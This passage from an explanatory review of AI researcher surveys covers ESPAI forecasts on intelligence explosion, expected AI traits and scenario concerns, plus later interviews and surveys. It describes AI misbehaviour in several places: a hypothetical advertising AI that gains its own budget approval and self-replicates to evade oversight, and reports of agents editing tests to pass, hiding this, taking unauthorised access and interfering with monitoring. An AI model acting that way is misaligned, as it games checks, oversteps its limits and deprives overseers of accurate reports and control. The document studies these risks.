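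Respondents disagreed a lot about the two-year period. In 2016, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 50 percent for a speed-up within two years, and from 1 to 25 percent for vastly better machines.

The difference between two years and thirty matters for the argument about AI risk. Developers may have time to find faults in one generation of systems before they build many more if a tenfold speed-up arrives fifteen years after HLMI, but may have to rely on the methods they already have if it arrives within two. A researcher can accept that AI will transform technology and still think that people will have time to correct their mistakes.

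Answers to another set of ESPAI questions suggest a reason to expect a slower change. AI Impacts asked respondents in 2016 how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much researcher effort. The median of 71 answers was 30 percent less. If progress changes by the same proportion each time effort halves or doubles, it grows roughly with the square root of effort:

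progress ∝ effort^0.51, because 0.5^0.51 ≈ 0.7

On that assumption, a tenfold speed-up would take almost 90 times as much effort. Developers can copy software, so even that might be possible if they had enough computers. AI researchers would also add to the effect by improving algorithms and chips. In 2016 respondents' median estimate was that AI progress would have been 50 percent lower with half as much progress in algorithms, and also 50 percent lower if the price of computing had fallen much less.

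This result is only an illustration, because it extrapolates far, from an answer about half the effort to 90 times the effort. The answers may also be unreliable. In 2023 respondents again put researcher effort among the inputs that mattered least, this time along with algorithms, but Grace and colleagues received so many answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent that they suspected some people had misunderstood the questions.

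### Why the medians stayed put

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, but none of the medians for the intelligence explosion questions changed. The simplest explanation is that these questions don't depend on when HLMI arrives, so respondents could expect it sooner without changing their estimates of how fast progress would be afterwards.

Still, a researcher could also have treated the year's progress as evidence about whether AI progress would become explosive, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write code and most AI research involves a lot of coding. The answers give no sign that many researchers reasoned this way by October 2023.

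Opinion could also have shifted without changing the medians. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so many answers cluster at figures such as 20 percent. Suppose 40 percent of respondents say less than 20, 20 percent say exactly 20, and 40 percent say more. Nearly a tenth of all respondents could then move from the low group to the high group, and the median would still be 20. Because of this clustering, a small change in opinion may also have been enough to move the one median that did change, from 50 to 60 percent for vastly better machines within thirty years.

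For the argument, the full answers are available, and they also changed little. The share of respondents who found it likely or quite likely fell from 33 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. With about 300 to 400 answers per wave, a difference of up to 7 points could easily be noise, so the results rule out a dramatic shift in opinion but not a modest one in either direction.

### Interviews with researchers in 2025

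By 2025, leading AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at companies building the most capable language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and four had previously worked at such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

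Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly, but 16 were somewhat sceptical of explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that even experts can't tell in advance which ideas will change the field, so it is hard to train a system to recognise them.

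Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Interviewees offered several explanations. People at the companies have watched their systems overcome one supposed limit after another, and they regularly discuss self-improvement at work. A university researcher who raises the subject may look like a crackpot. Some interviewees also pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate to investors.

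If this divide is real, the ESPAI results may lean towards the academic view. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But most industry researchers don't work at the handful of companies in the interviews, so the effect on the three questions is hard to guess.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is consistent with their scepticism about explosive growth. In 18 interviews, people said automated research would make other AI risks worse by speeding everything up. Even a threefold speed-up would do that, and it would fall far short of the explosion in the ESPAI.

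The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found many of them through workshops, personal contacts and searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so people who had already thought about an intelligence explosion were bound to be overrepresented. The interviewees also heard a definition of an intelligence explosion that didn't specify a tenfold speed-up or a five-year limit, so a researcher could accept it and still reject the ESPAI's version.

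### Forecasts from a mixed panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a group of forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so many of them are not machine learning researchers. The Institute compares them with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey wave from November and December 2025, whose questions the Institute designed partly to learn about AI that improves AI.

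The panel forecast measurable signs of such a process, including the best score by an AI system on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. By the time the Institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 percent on one set of problems. A reader commented that this set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it looks in percentages, but experts had expected it to take five years.

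The experts' economic forecasts were far from explosive. They expected the value of top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee in 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. That is about 7 percent growth a year until 2030 and less than 5 percent a year in the following decade. They also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, about the middle of the International Energy Agency's projected range.

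These forecasts are only indirect evidence on the three ESPAI questions. If investors already expect fast progress, a company's value may not jump when the progress arrives. A panellist might also expect slow growth because they think HLMI is far away, but still believe an explosion would follow it. The ESPAI avoids the second problem by telling respondents to assume that HLMI exists.

### From partial automation to an explosion

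Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI research to be automated gradually. Seventeen of the 25 described roughly the same path, in which AI systems first help researchers write code, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone.

Even the last of these stages would not by itself meet the ESPAI argument's condition that AI systems do nearly all research and development. That condition covers every field, including drug trials and other work that takes months in a laboratory.

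At the earlier stages, research might go only a little faster. If AI systems instantly finished work that had filled a quarter of a company's research time, and everything else went at the old speed, research would be 1.33 times as fast. To make it more than ten times as fast under the same assumptions, AI systems would have to take over work that had filled more than 90 percent of research time.

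Well-known researchers have begun to write about a possible intelligence explosion. The deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. But people who choose to write a paper on this subject are bound to take it more seriously than most researchers do. Finding out whether the typical researcher has become more convinced since 2023 would require a new survey that put the same argument, with the same five answer options, to a similar random sample.

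## What will advanced AI systems be like? The questions on traits and explanations

Whether fast AI progress is dangerous depends a lot on how the resulting systems behave and whether people can tell why. In 2023 AI Impacts added two questions about this to the ESPAI. One covers eleven traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the other covers whether users in 2028 will be able to find out why an AI system made a particular choice.

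Most respondents expected advanced AI systems to reach their goals in unexpected ways and often surprise people. Seeking power was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Sixty-one percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 could know the true reasons for a typical system's choices.

### The eleven traits

For each of eleven traits, respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the leading AI systems would have it in 2043, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They could also answer that they did not understand. Grace and colleagues chose traits that people often connect with AI risk. The traits concern alignment, trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction, capabilities and jailbreakability, which is how easily a user can talk a system out of its safety rules. The table covers six of them.

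| Trait | Answers |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Be able to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans | 69.1% "likely" or "very likely" |
| Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, without humans intending it | Median of "even chance" or higher |
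| Can be trusted to accurately explain their actions | Median of "even chance" |
| Take actions to attain power | Median below "even chance" |

The other five traits all had medians of "even chance" or higher. Between 649 and 667 people rated each trait, so the margin of error is at most 4 percentage points.

Respondents were rarely certain. Neither "very likely" nor "very unlikely" drew more than 55 percent of responses for any trait. Even for the trait at the top of the table, at least 27 percent of respondents must have chosen "likely".

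Respondents could rate a trait as likely without being worried about it. An AI system finds an unexpected way to achieve a goal when it proves a theorem by a method no mathematician had considered, but also when it gets a high score by exploiting a bug in the scoring program. The 82.3 percent who expected this trait may have had either in mind. The trait about accurate explanations would be good news, but the median answer for it was only an even chance.

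### Why power-seeking matters more than the other traits

A wrong objective does limited damage while people can still correct it. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its advertising and scores the system by the number of clicks. It buys worthless clicks from automated accounts, the finance team notices at the end of the month, and somebody switches the system off.

Suppose the system has also gained the right to approve its own budget and started a second copy of itself on rented servers, because both help it collect clicks. Its objective is no worse than before, but the month-end check may no longer stop it.

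Power-seeking links a wrong objective to a catastrophe in arguments like Carlsmith's. Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister of the eleven traits for this reason. Researchers who expect misaligned systems but not power-seeking ones might predict many expensive accidents but not that people will lose control.

Many respondents seem to have expected inventive systems that do not seek power. The valid and excluded answers add up to nearly the same total for every trait, which suggests that the same group of about 670 people rated all eleven. If so, 82.3 percent of them thought that some systems would probably find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and at least half rated power-seeking "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These shares total more than 132 percent, so at least about three in ten respondents held both views.

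### How much doubt the answers show

The median answer for power-seeking would be below "even chance" whether 51 percent or 80 percent of respondents had chosen one of the two lowest answers. At 51 percent, about ten people changing their answers could have moved the median. Power-seeking was also the lowest-rated of the eleven traits, which doesn't depend on where the median fell, but Grace and colleagues stress that respondents reached no consensus even on this trait.

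"Unlikely" is also a milder answer than it sounds, since it covers probabilities from 10 to 40 percent. Carlsmith's own estimates show that somebody can take the risk seriously and still give a figure in this range. The product of his first four probabilities is the chance that deployed systems seek power in unintended ways by 2070 and do more than a trillion dollars of damage:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135

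This event has much stricter conditions than the one in the ESPAI, so Carlsmith might well have given the survey's event a higher probability. Still, few engineers would accept a 13.5 percent chance of an accident on that scale.

The date may also have lowered the answers. Respondents judged systems in 2043, whether or not HLMI exists by then. The survey's combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, and a straight line between those points gives 42 percent for 2043. A respondent could accept that figure and think that systems will seek power only once they reach HLMI, and then with a probability of 90 percent. Their answer for 2043 should be 0.42 × 0.90, or about 38 percent, which counts as "unlikely" even though they agree almost completely with the argument about power-seeking.

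The same reasoning could explain why respondents took Russell's passage seriously but doubted this trait. Russell's claim about acquiring resources applies to any "sufficiently capable" system, so a researcher can accept it and still doubt that any system will be that capable by 2043.

Timing probably does not explain all of the doubt, though. HLMI also requires machines to beat people at every physical task, and a system could seek power on a computer network long before it could do physical tasks such as folding laundry. Most respondents also expected some systems in 2043 to talk like a human expert on most topics, so they were not imagining weak systems. But a system can talk well about a subject without being able to carry out a long plan, and seeking power probably requires planning.

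The doubt is more striking because the statement says "at least some", so one leading system would be enough to make it true. If there were 20 leading systems in 2043, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of seeking power, the chance that at least one would do so is 64 percent. For that chance to fall to 30 percent, each system's chance would have to be below 2 percent.

However, leading systems are unlikely to be independent, because developers use similar methods and train on similar data. A tendency that appears in one company's system may well appear in the others. If all 20 either had the trait or lacked it, a 30 percent chance for "at least some" would also be a 30 percent chance for each. For respondents who thought of AI systems this way, "at least some" was not an especially easy condition to meet.

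The wording also covers systems that someone deliberately builds to seek power. The deception trait is narrower because it excludes deception that people intended, yet its median was higher.

### What respondents may have meant by "power"

Instrumental convergence does not require a machine to be ambitious. A system that obtains extra computing time because this helps it finish a calculation has gained a little power in the relevant sense, regardless of what goes on inside it. Someone who reads "take actions to attain power" may think of a politician or a general, and reject the idea because they don't believe a machine could be ambitious.

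Respondents may have read "power" narrowly, to mean something like control over institutions or over many people. They rated power-seeking as less likely than deception, yet people who deceive somebody to get what they want usually gain some influence over that person's decisions. If that influence counts as power, power-seeking should be at least about as likely as deception.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees the ratings of the eleven traits as a sign of careless thinking. He argues that some traits imply others, so the probabilities are not even close to consistent. This criticism is too harsh for the ratings of the six traits in the table. More respondents expected systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals than expected them to surprise people *frequently*, which is consistent because the second trait is harder to satisfy. Whether the ratings of deception and power-seeking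 conflict depends on how much the word "power" covers.

Few respondents said they found the wording confusing. For each trait, Grace and colleagues excluded between 2 and 18 answers, always less than 3 percent, because the respondent had chosen "I don't understand". But this option identifies only people who know they are confused. A respondent who was sure that "power" meant political power would have had no reason to choose it.

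Respondents were not asked to explain their ratings, so the same low rating could reflect different views of the argument for AI risk. Some who doubted the trait may have rejected instrumental convergence, while others may have trusted developers to prevent power-seeking or thought 2043 was too early.

### Will users in 2028 know why a system made a choice?

Grace and colleagues included a question about explanations partly because people who could see a system's real reasons might discover a wrong objective, or a plan to gain power, before the system did much harm. They also cite the risk of unjust bias.

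Respondents judged whether users of "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028" would be able to know "the true reasons" for a system's particular choice. In the question, this means that the system "correctly explains its internal decision-making process in a way humans can understand", whether or not the choice itself is correct.

For example, a system might correctly identify a photographed mole as cancerous but give a false explanation. The explanation might cite the mole's ragged edge when the system actually relied on a ruler in the photo, because doctors often place one beside moles that already worry them.

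These are the 912 answers, as the 2025 journal version reports them:

| Chance that users in 2028 can know a system's true reasons | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| Even odds (40–60%) | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

The figures add up to 101 percent because of rounding. AI Impacts' web page summarising the 2023 survey gives "very unlikely" as 5 percent, which brings the total to 80. This is probably a slip, and it makes respondents look much less pessimistic than they were. Only 20 percent thought users would have a better than even chance of knowing a system's reasons.

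For 2043, respondents' median answer was an even chance that some systems could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions". Their answers for 2028 seem less hopeful, but that question was about *typical* leading systems, whereas one exceptional system would be enough in 2043. A researcher could therefore give the higher answer for 2043 without expecting typical systems to improve at all.

The 2043 answer is less reassuring than it looks, because at least half of respondents gave at most a 50% chance that even one leading AI system would explain itself reliably in that year.

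Researchers might doubt that AI systems will seek power because they expect users to understand why the systems act as they do, and think people would therefore spot and fix power-seeking. The answers about 2028 make this explanation less likely, at least for the near future. However, the published results do not show whether the same people doubted both traits, and developers have better tools than users for studying what happens inside their systems.

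### What AI systems had done by late 2026

In August 2023, before the survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues identified more than a dozen AI systems that had learned to deceive other agents. Their paper, *AI Deception*, looked for behaviour that people would regard as deceptive in a human, and set aside whether the systems really had beliefs or goals. Mowshowitz could not see how unintended deception of humans could fail to appear by 2043.

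More evidence has come from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. By late 2026, testers had measured how often agents cheat on tasks, and developers had published cases of agents exceeding their instructions. An agent cheats if, for instance, it is asked to repair a program and instead changes the test the program fails.

Cheating is most relevant to the trait that respondents thought most likely, finding unexpected solutions. An agent that cheats gets the result that the test rewards in a way that the person who set the task did not intend. Leading systems had therefore shown this trait about 17 years before 2043, the date in the question. Developers could still remove it by then, but it would be hard to train a system never to find an unexpected solution without also losing many of the good ones.

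The evidence is less clear on whether AI systems *frequently* surprise people. Cheating rates measure how often agents cheat in a set of tests, and anyone who designs a test for cheating already expects some cheating. A user who gives an agent ordinary work may be much more surprised by it, but the rate in ordinary work may be quite different.

An agent can cheat openly, by changing a test and saying so, or deceptively, by presenting the repaired program as its own honest work. A single figure for cheating doesn't separate the two. When agents hide what they did, their accounts of their own actions are clearly unreliable. This is evidence against typical systems giving trustworthy explanations in 2028, but it can't show that no system will be trustworthy in 2043.

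The closest evidence on power-seeking comes from cases of agents exceeding their instructions. An agent that takes access nobody gave it because it needs that access to finish a job is doing, on a small scale, what instrumental convergence predicts. If "take actions to attain power" is read broadly, this behavior already counts as the trait, and the respondents who called it unlikely were wrong.

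The argument for catastrophe requires more than this. An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut, finishes its task and stops has not tried to keep its new access or to prevent anyone from correcting it. An agent that interferes with its monitoring comes closer to doing so, but it may have misread an instruction as permission. People would need to know the agent's true reasons to tell a misunderstanding from an attempt to escape control, and most respondents doubted that users could know them even in 2028.

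## How much concern do named scenarios deserve?

In 2023 AI Impacts described eleven harmful scenarios to ESPAI respondents and asked how much concern each one deserved. Two of the scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals, so the answers show how concern about misalignment compares with concern about other harms, such as deepfakes and economic inequality.

The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by number of "extreme" answers. In a larger 2024 survey, misinformation was again the harm researchers chose most often, and about 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI.

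### The eleven scenarios

AI Impacts asked 1,345 people, a little under half of the 2023 respondents, how much concern each scenario deserved over the next thirty years. The options were "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" and "extreme concern". For each scenario, Grace and colleagues left out between 2 and 22 answers of "I don't understand".

The table lists the scenarios from most to fewest "extreme" answers. Grace and colleagues give exact shares for six of them in the text, show the rest in a chart, and write that every scenario passed 30 percent.

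| Rank by "extreme" answers | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others | 71% |
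| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse, for example in hiring | Over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe | Over 30% |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI systems and less with other humans | Over 30% |
| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
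| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | Over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in life | Over 30% |

Each scenario received about 1,300 answers, so the seven-point gap between false information and manipulation is too large to be noise. The three scenarios at 71 to 73 percent are too close to rank.

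Respondents could also add their own scenario under "other". Only 115 did, and 75 percent of them rated it a substantial or extreme concern. AI Impacts writes in its summary of the survey that at least a third of participants gave one of these two ratings to each scenario and to "other". For "other", this is true only of the people who added a scenario, and they are likely to be worried about the scenario they added. About 86 people rated their own scenario that highly, which is 6 percent of everyone who got the question.

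### Where the wrong-goals scenarios rank

The catastrophe scenario, which begins "A powerful AI system has its goals not set right, causing a catastrophe", ranks seventh by "extreme" answers. The published figures can narrow down its rank by "substantial" and "extreme" answers combined.

According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, six scenarios passed 50 percent on the combined count. Five of them are the first five in the table. The sixth can't be economic powerlessness, which is at 47 percent, so it must be one of the remaining five scenarios. If it is the goals catastrophe, that scenario ranks sixth on the combined count, one place higher than by "extreme" answers alone. If not, the goals catastrophe has a share between 30 and 50 percent and ranks seventh or lower.

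The other wrong-goals scenario, in which AI systems reduce the human role in decisions, ranks tenth by "extreme" answers. Only one more scenario could have exceeded 50 percent on the combined count, so at least one of the two wrong-goals scenarios must have fallen short of half.

A scenario's rank can depend heavily on which answers are counted. Suppose 100 people rate two scenarios like this:

| | A little | Substantial | Extreme | Substantial or extreme |
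|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 15 | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Scenario B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Scenario A has a much higher combined count, but eight times as many people are extremely concerned about scenario B. If "a little" scores 1 point, "substantial" 2 and "extreme" 3, both scenarios average 1.9.

In the ESPAI, the same five scenarios lead whether they are ranked by "extreme" answers alone or by "substantial" and "extreme" answers combined. False information comes first and manipulation of public opinion second on both counts. Dangerous groups making powerful tools rank behind inequality by "extreme" answers but slightly ahead of it on the combined count, which is the only visible change.

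### What "concern" mixes together

Grace and colleagues point out that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the results can't separate these reasons. Take a scenario with a 90 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm, and another with a 5 percent chance of doing 180. The expected harm is the same:

0.90 × 10 = 9 and 0.05 × 180 = 9

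Three people could agree on how likely and how harmful both scenarios are and still rate their concern differently. Someone who rates concern by expected harm should give both scenarios the same rating, while someone who goes mainly by likelihood will rate the mild one higher and someone who goes mainly by severity will rate the severe one higher.

The mixture of likelihood and harm in a rating also differs between scenarios. People were already spreading deepfakes in 2023, so respondents had little reason to doubt that AI would make false information easier to spread, and their ratings mostly depended on how much harm they expected. The goals scenario specifies a "catastrophe", so respondents mainly had to judge how likely it was. Even then, one respondent may call a 1 percent chance of catastrophe an extreme concern, while another may need a 30 percent chance to choose anything above "a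 little".

The questions describe severe scenarios, which also makes the results hard to compare with those of other surveys. Grace and colleagues compare the 47 percent for economic powerlessness with public polls about AI and jobs. In a YouGov poll, 50 percent were concerned about AI replacing jobs, and in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68 percent were concerned about mass unemployment. They suggest that people may consider more extreme scenarios less likely. That can't be the whole explanation, because mass unemployment worried more people than AI replacing jobs did, even though it is the worse outcome.

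Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained about a different kind of vagueness. He says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios did not make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when. He mainly objects to speculating about extinction without a mechanism. The eleven-scenario question is less vague, since most of the scenarios include a mechanism and all cover the same thirty-year period. But respondents still had to decide for themselves how capable a "powerful" AI system was.

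Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks the worries are "in all the wrong places" and is astonished that deepfakes rank first. He argues that anyone who sees at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction should be extremely concerned about it, and many ESPAI respondents gave at least that probability. He suggests that respondents may have been thinking of today's AI when they rated their concern and of much more advanced systems when they estimated the chance of extinction. He also considers whether they expressed concern for social reasons.

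His criticism is strongest if "concern" means expected harm. But respondents rated each scenario separately rather than ranking them, so a person could rate deepfakes and a catastrophe caused by an AI with badly set goals as equally extreme concerns. A high share for deepfakes shows that many people's concern passed the threshold, not that they thought deepfakes were worse than extinction.

Researchers could use the anonymised data to test whether respondents were inconsistent. Nearly everyone in the survey also estimated the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, so most of the 1,345 people who rated the scenarios will have answered both questions. If many of those who put that probability at 10 percent or more chose "no concern" or "a little concern" for both wrong-goals scenarios, Mowshowitz would have a good case. Some of them might still have been thinking of extinction by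 another route, such as an engineered virus.

### Concern and belief in misalignment

The goals catastrophe combines several steps of the argument, so a respondent's concern about it says little about whether they accept any particular step.

Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance that developers will set a powerful system's goals wrongly, but only a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. The chance of catastrophe from wrong goals is then 0.8 percent, and the researcher might reasonably choose "a little concern". A colleague puts the chance of wrong goals at only 10 percent, but thinks half of such failures would end in catastrophe. That makes the chance of catastrophe 5 percent, which could justify "extreme concern". The colleague is much less convinced that alignment is hard, but is more worried about the outcome.

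The two wrong-goals scenarios don't cover all of the concern about misalignment, because misalignment can also contribute to scenarios that don't mention goals. A recommendation system that maximises viewing time might shift public opinion without anyone intending it to, and a hiring system might learn to discriminate because its developers trained it to copy past decisions. The scenarios about manipulation and bias include these cases along with others, such as a government deliberately using AI for propaganda.

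More than 30 percent of respondents thought each wrong-goals scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, so this worry extends beyond a small fringe. But it is not the field's most common worry, because five other scenarios ranked above both of them on either count.

These results are compatible with respondents' doubts about power-seeking, because even a small chance of catastrophe could be enough to concern somebody.

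### A larger survey with an open question

Researchers at University College London asked about AI's harms in a different way. They first published their results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers about risk further. It reports on 4,260 responses, about one and a half times as many as the ESPAI received in 2023.

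They started with papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in four subject areas: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. These papers had 165,226 different authors, and the team invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, by e-mail in June and July 2024.

This population is broader than the ESPAI's because it includes scientists from other fields who apply AI methods and social scientists who study AI. Of those who responded, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and 75 percent said their job mostly involved AI. Respondents worked in 92 countries, with the largest groups in the United States (25 percent) and the United Kingdom (11 percent).

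O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3 percent of the people they invited. They offered no payment, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond.

One of their questions came from a survey of the British public. Respondents saw a list of possible harms and selected the ways in which they thought AI could have a negative impact on people's lives. Tech Brew (2025) gives the shares for the four most common choices:

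| Possible harm | Researchers who selected it |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and fake news | 77% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% |
| More cybercrime | 59% |
| Less social interaction | 47% |

The British public chose the same top three, but put worse customer service fourth. Misinformation also leads the ESPAI ranking, even though that survey used a different sample and different wording. The two surveys' percentages are not comparable, because selecting a harm means only that AI *could* cause it, whereas ESPAI respondents judged how much concern it deserved.

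The researchers also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 of them wrote something. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, and could put one answer into as many as three. These are some of the results:

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
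| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment of humans | 1.0% |

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by a team member who did most of the sorting, concludes that researchers' concerns are far more varied and immediate than stories about extinction suggest. Existential risk was not among the ten most common worries. O'Donovan and colleagues call the low figure a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

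The figure depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. The team counted existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment separately, although one argument connects all three. Together they cover between 4.0 and 8.4 percent of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. At 8.4 percent, they would rank fourth in the table, ahead of jobs.

Even combined, the misalignment categories do not rank first. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, about three times the highest possible total for the misalignment categories. One respondent who worried about malicious use explicitly dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence and blamed people who use much simpler AI for their own benefit.

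An open question about one worry also tends to produce a small share for each answer. The shares for all 51 categories add up to about 137 percent, so the average category has 2.7 percent, slightly less than the 3.4 percent for existential risk. A researcher who is extremely concerned about a goals catastrophe but even more worried about misinformation would count only towards misinformation. The 3.4 percent therefore doesn't contradict the ESPAI result that more than 30 percent thought a goals catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern.

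O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, but their results make this less clear. Of the respondents, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey did not define, is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Few of those who thought it inevitable gave existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed).

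The paper criticises the ESPAI for asking respondents to put probabilities on extinction, on the grounds that this hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk. The criticism is fair for a single extinction figure, but it overlooks the eleven-scenario question, which asks for no probabilities and covers inequality, bias and authoritarian control.

### More recent surveys

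*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asks experts about named risks, but its results can't serve as an update to the ESPAI ranking because its 272 participants are specialists in AI risk. Ninety-nine percent of them had worked on the subject for at least two years. In the 2023 ESPAI, only about 10 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

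Researchers may have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower speed and 38 percent a faster one. The questions are too different to measure a change, because the AI Impacts respondents had to assume that any slowdown would affect all AI projects equally. Someone could oppose a slowdown of that kind and still want the leading companies to slow down.

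## Agree or disagree: two surveys that put the premises as statements

Researchers answer most ESPAI questions with probabilities, dates or ratings. In two smaller surveys, researchers read statements about AI and said whether they agreed. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the views of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works on human language. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the views of 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

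Among the NLP researchers, 73 percent agreed that AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 36 percent agreed that it could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. In Field's survey, 77 percent thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 percent thought these risks were generally overstated. Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the research on AI safety, but the evidence for this is weak.

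### What agreement measures

Someone who gives a probability shows how likely they think an event is. Someone who agrees with a statement shows only that their view lies on one side of a line, and the position of the line depends on the wording. Suppose three researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2, 15 and 60 percent:

| Statement | 2% | 15% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will cause a catastrophe | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees |
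| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe | Could go either way | Probably agrees | Agrees |
| Researchers should be concerned about an AI catastrophe | Probably agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

The respondents' opinions are the same in every row, but the share who agree could be a third or all of them, depending on how the statement is worded. If 70 percent of researchers agree with one step of an argument and 40 percent with another, the second statement may have been more strongly worded.

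Agreement also doesn't measure how important a researcher thinks AI risk is. A researcher who agrees that it should be a priority might put it first or twentieth on a list of priorities.

The answer options also affect how much agreement each survey reports. Michael and colleagues offered "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree", and told respondents to pick a side even if they had only a slight preference. Their agreement figures therefore include people who were almost undecided. Field's scale had a neutral option, so people who did not agree with a statement may have chosen that instead of disagreeing. If 40 people agree with a statement, 40 disagree and 20 are undecided, Field's format gives 40 percent agreement, while Michael and colleagues' format gives 50 percent if the undecided split evenly.

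People tend to agree with statements they read, and showing a random half of respondents the opposite statement would help correct for this. In a later version of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) explain that they decided against this because it would have complicated the analysis. Field included statements both for and against concern about AI, but showed everyone the same versions.

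### Language-processing researchers in 2022

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. They targeted people who had co-written at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (5 percent) took part.

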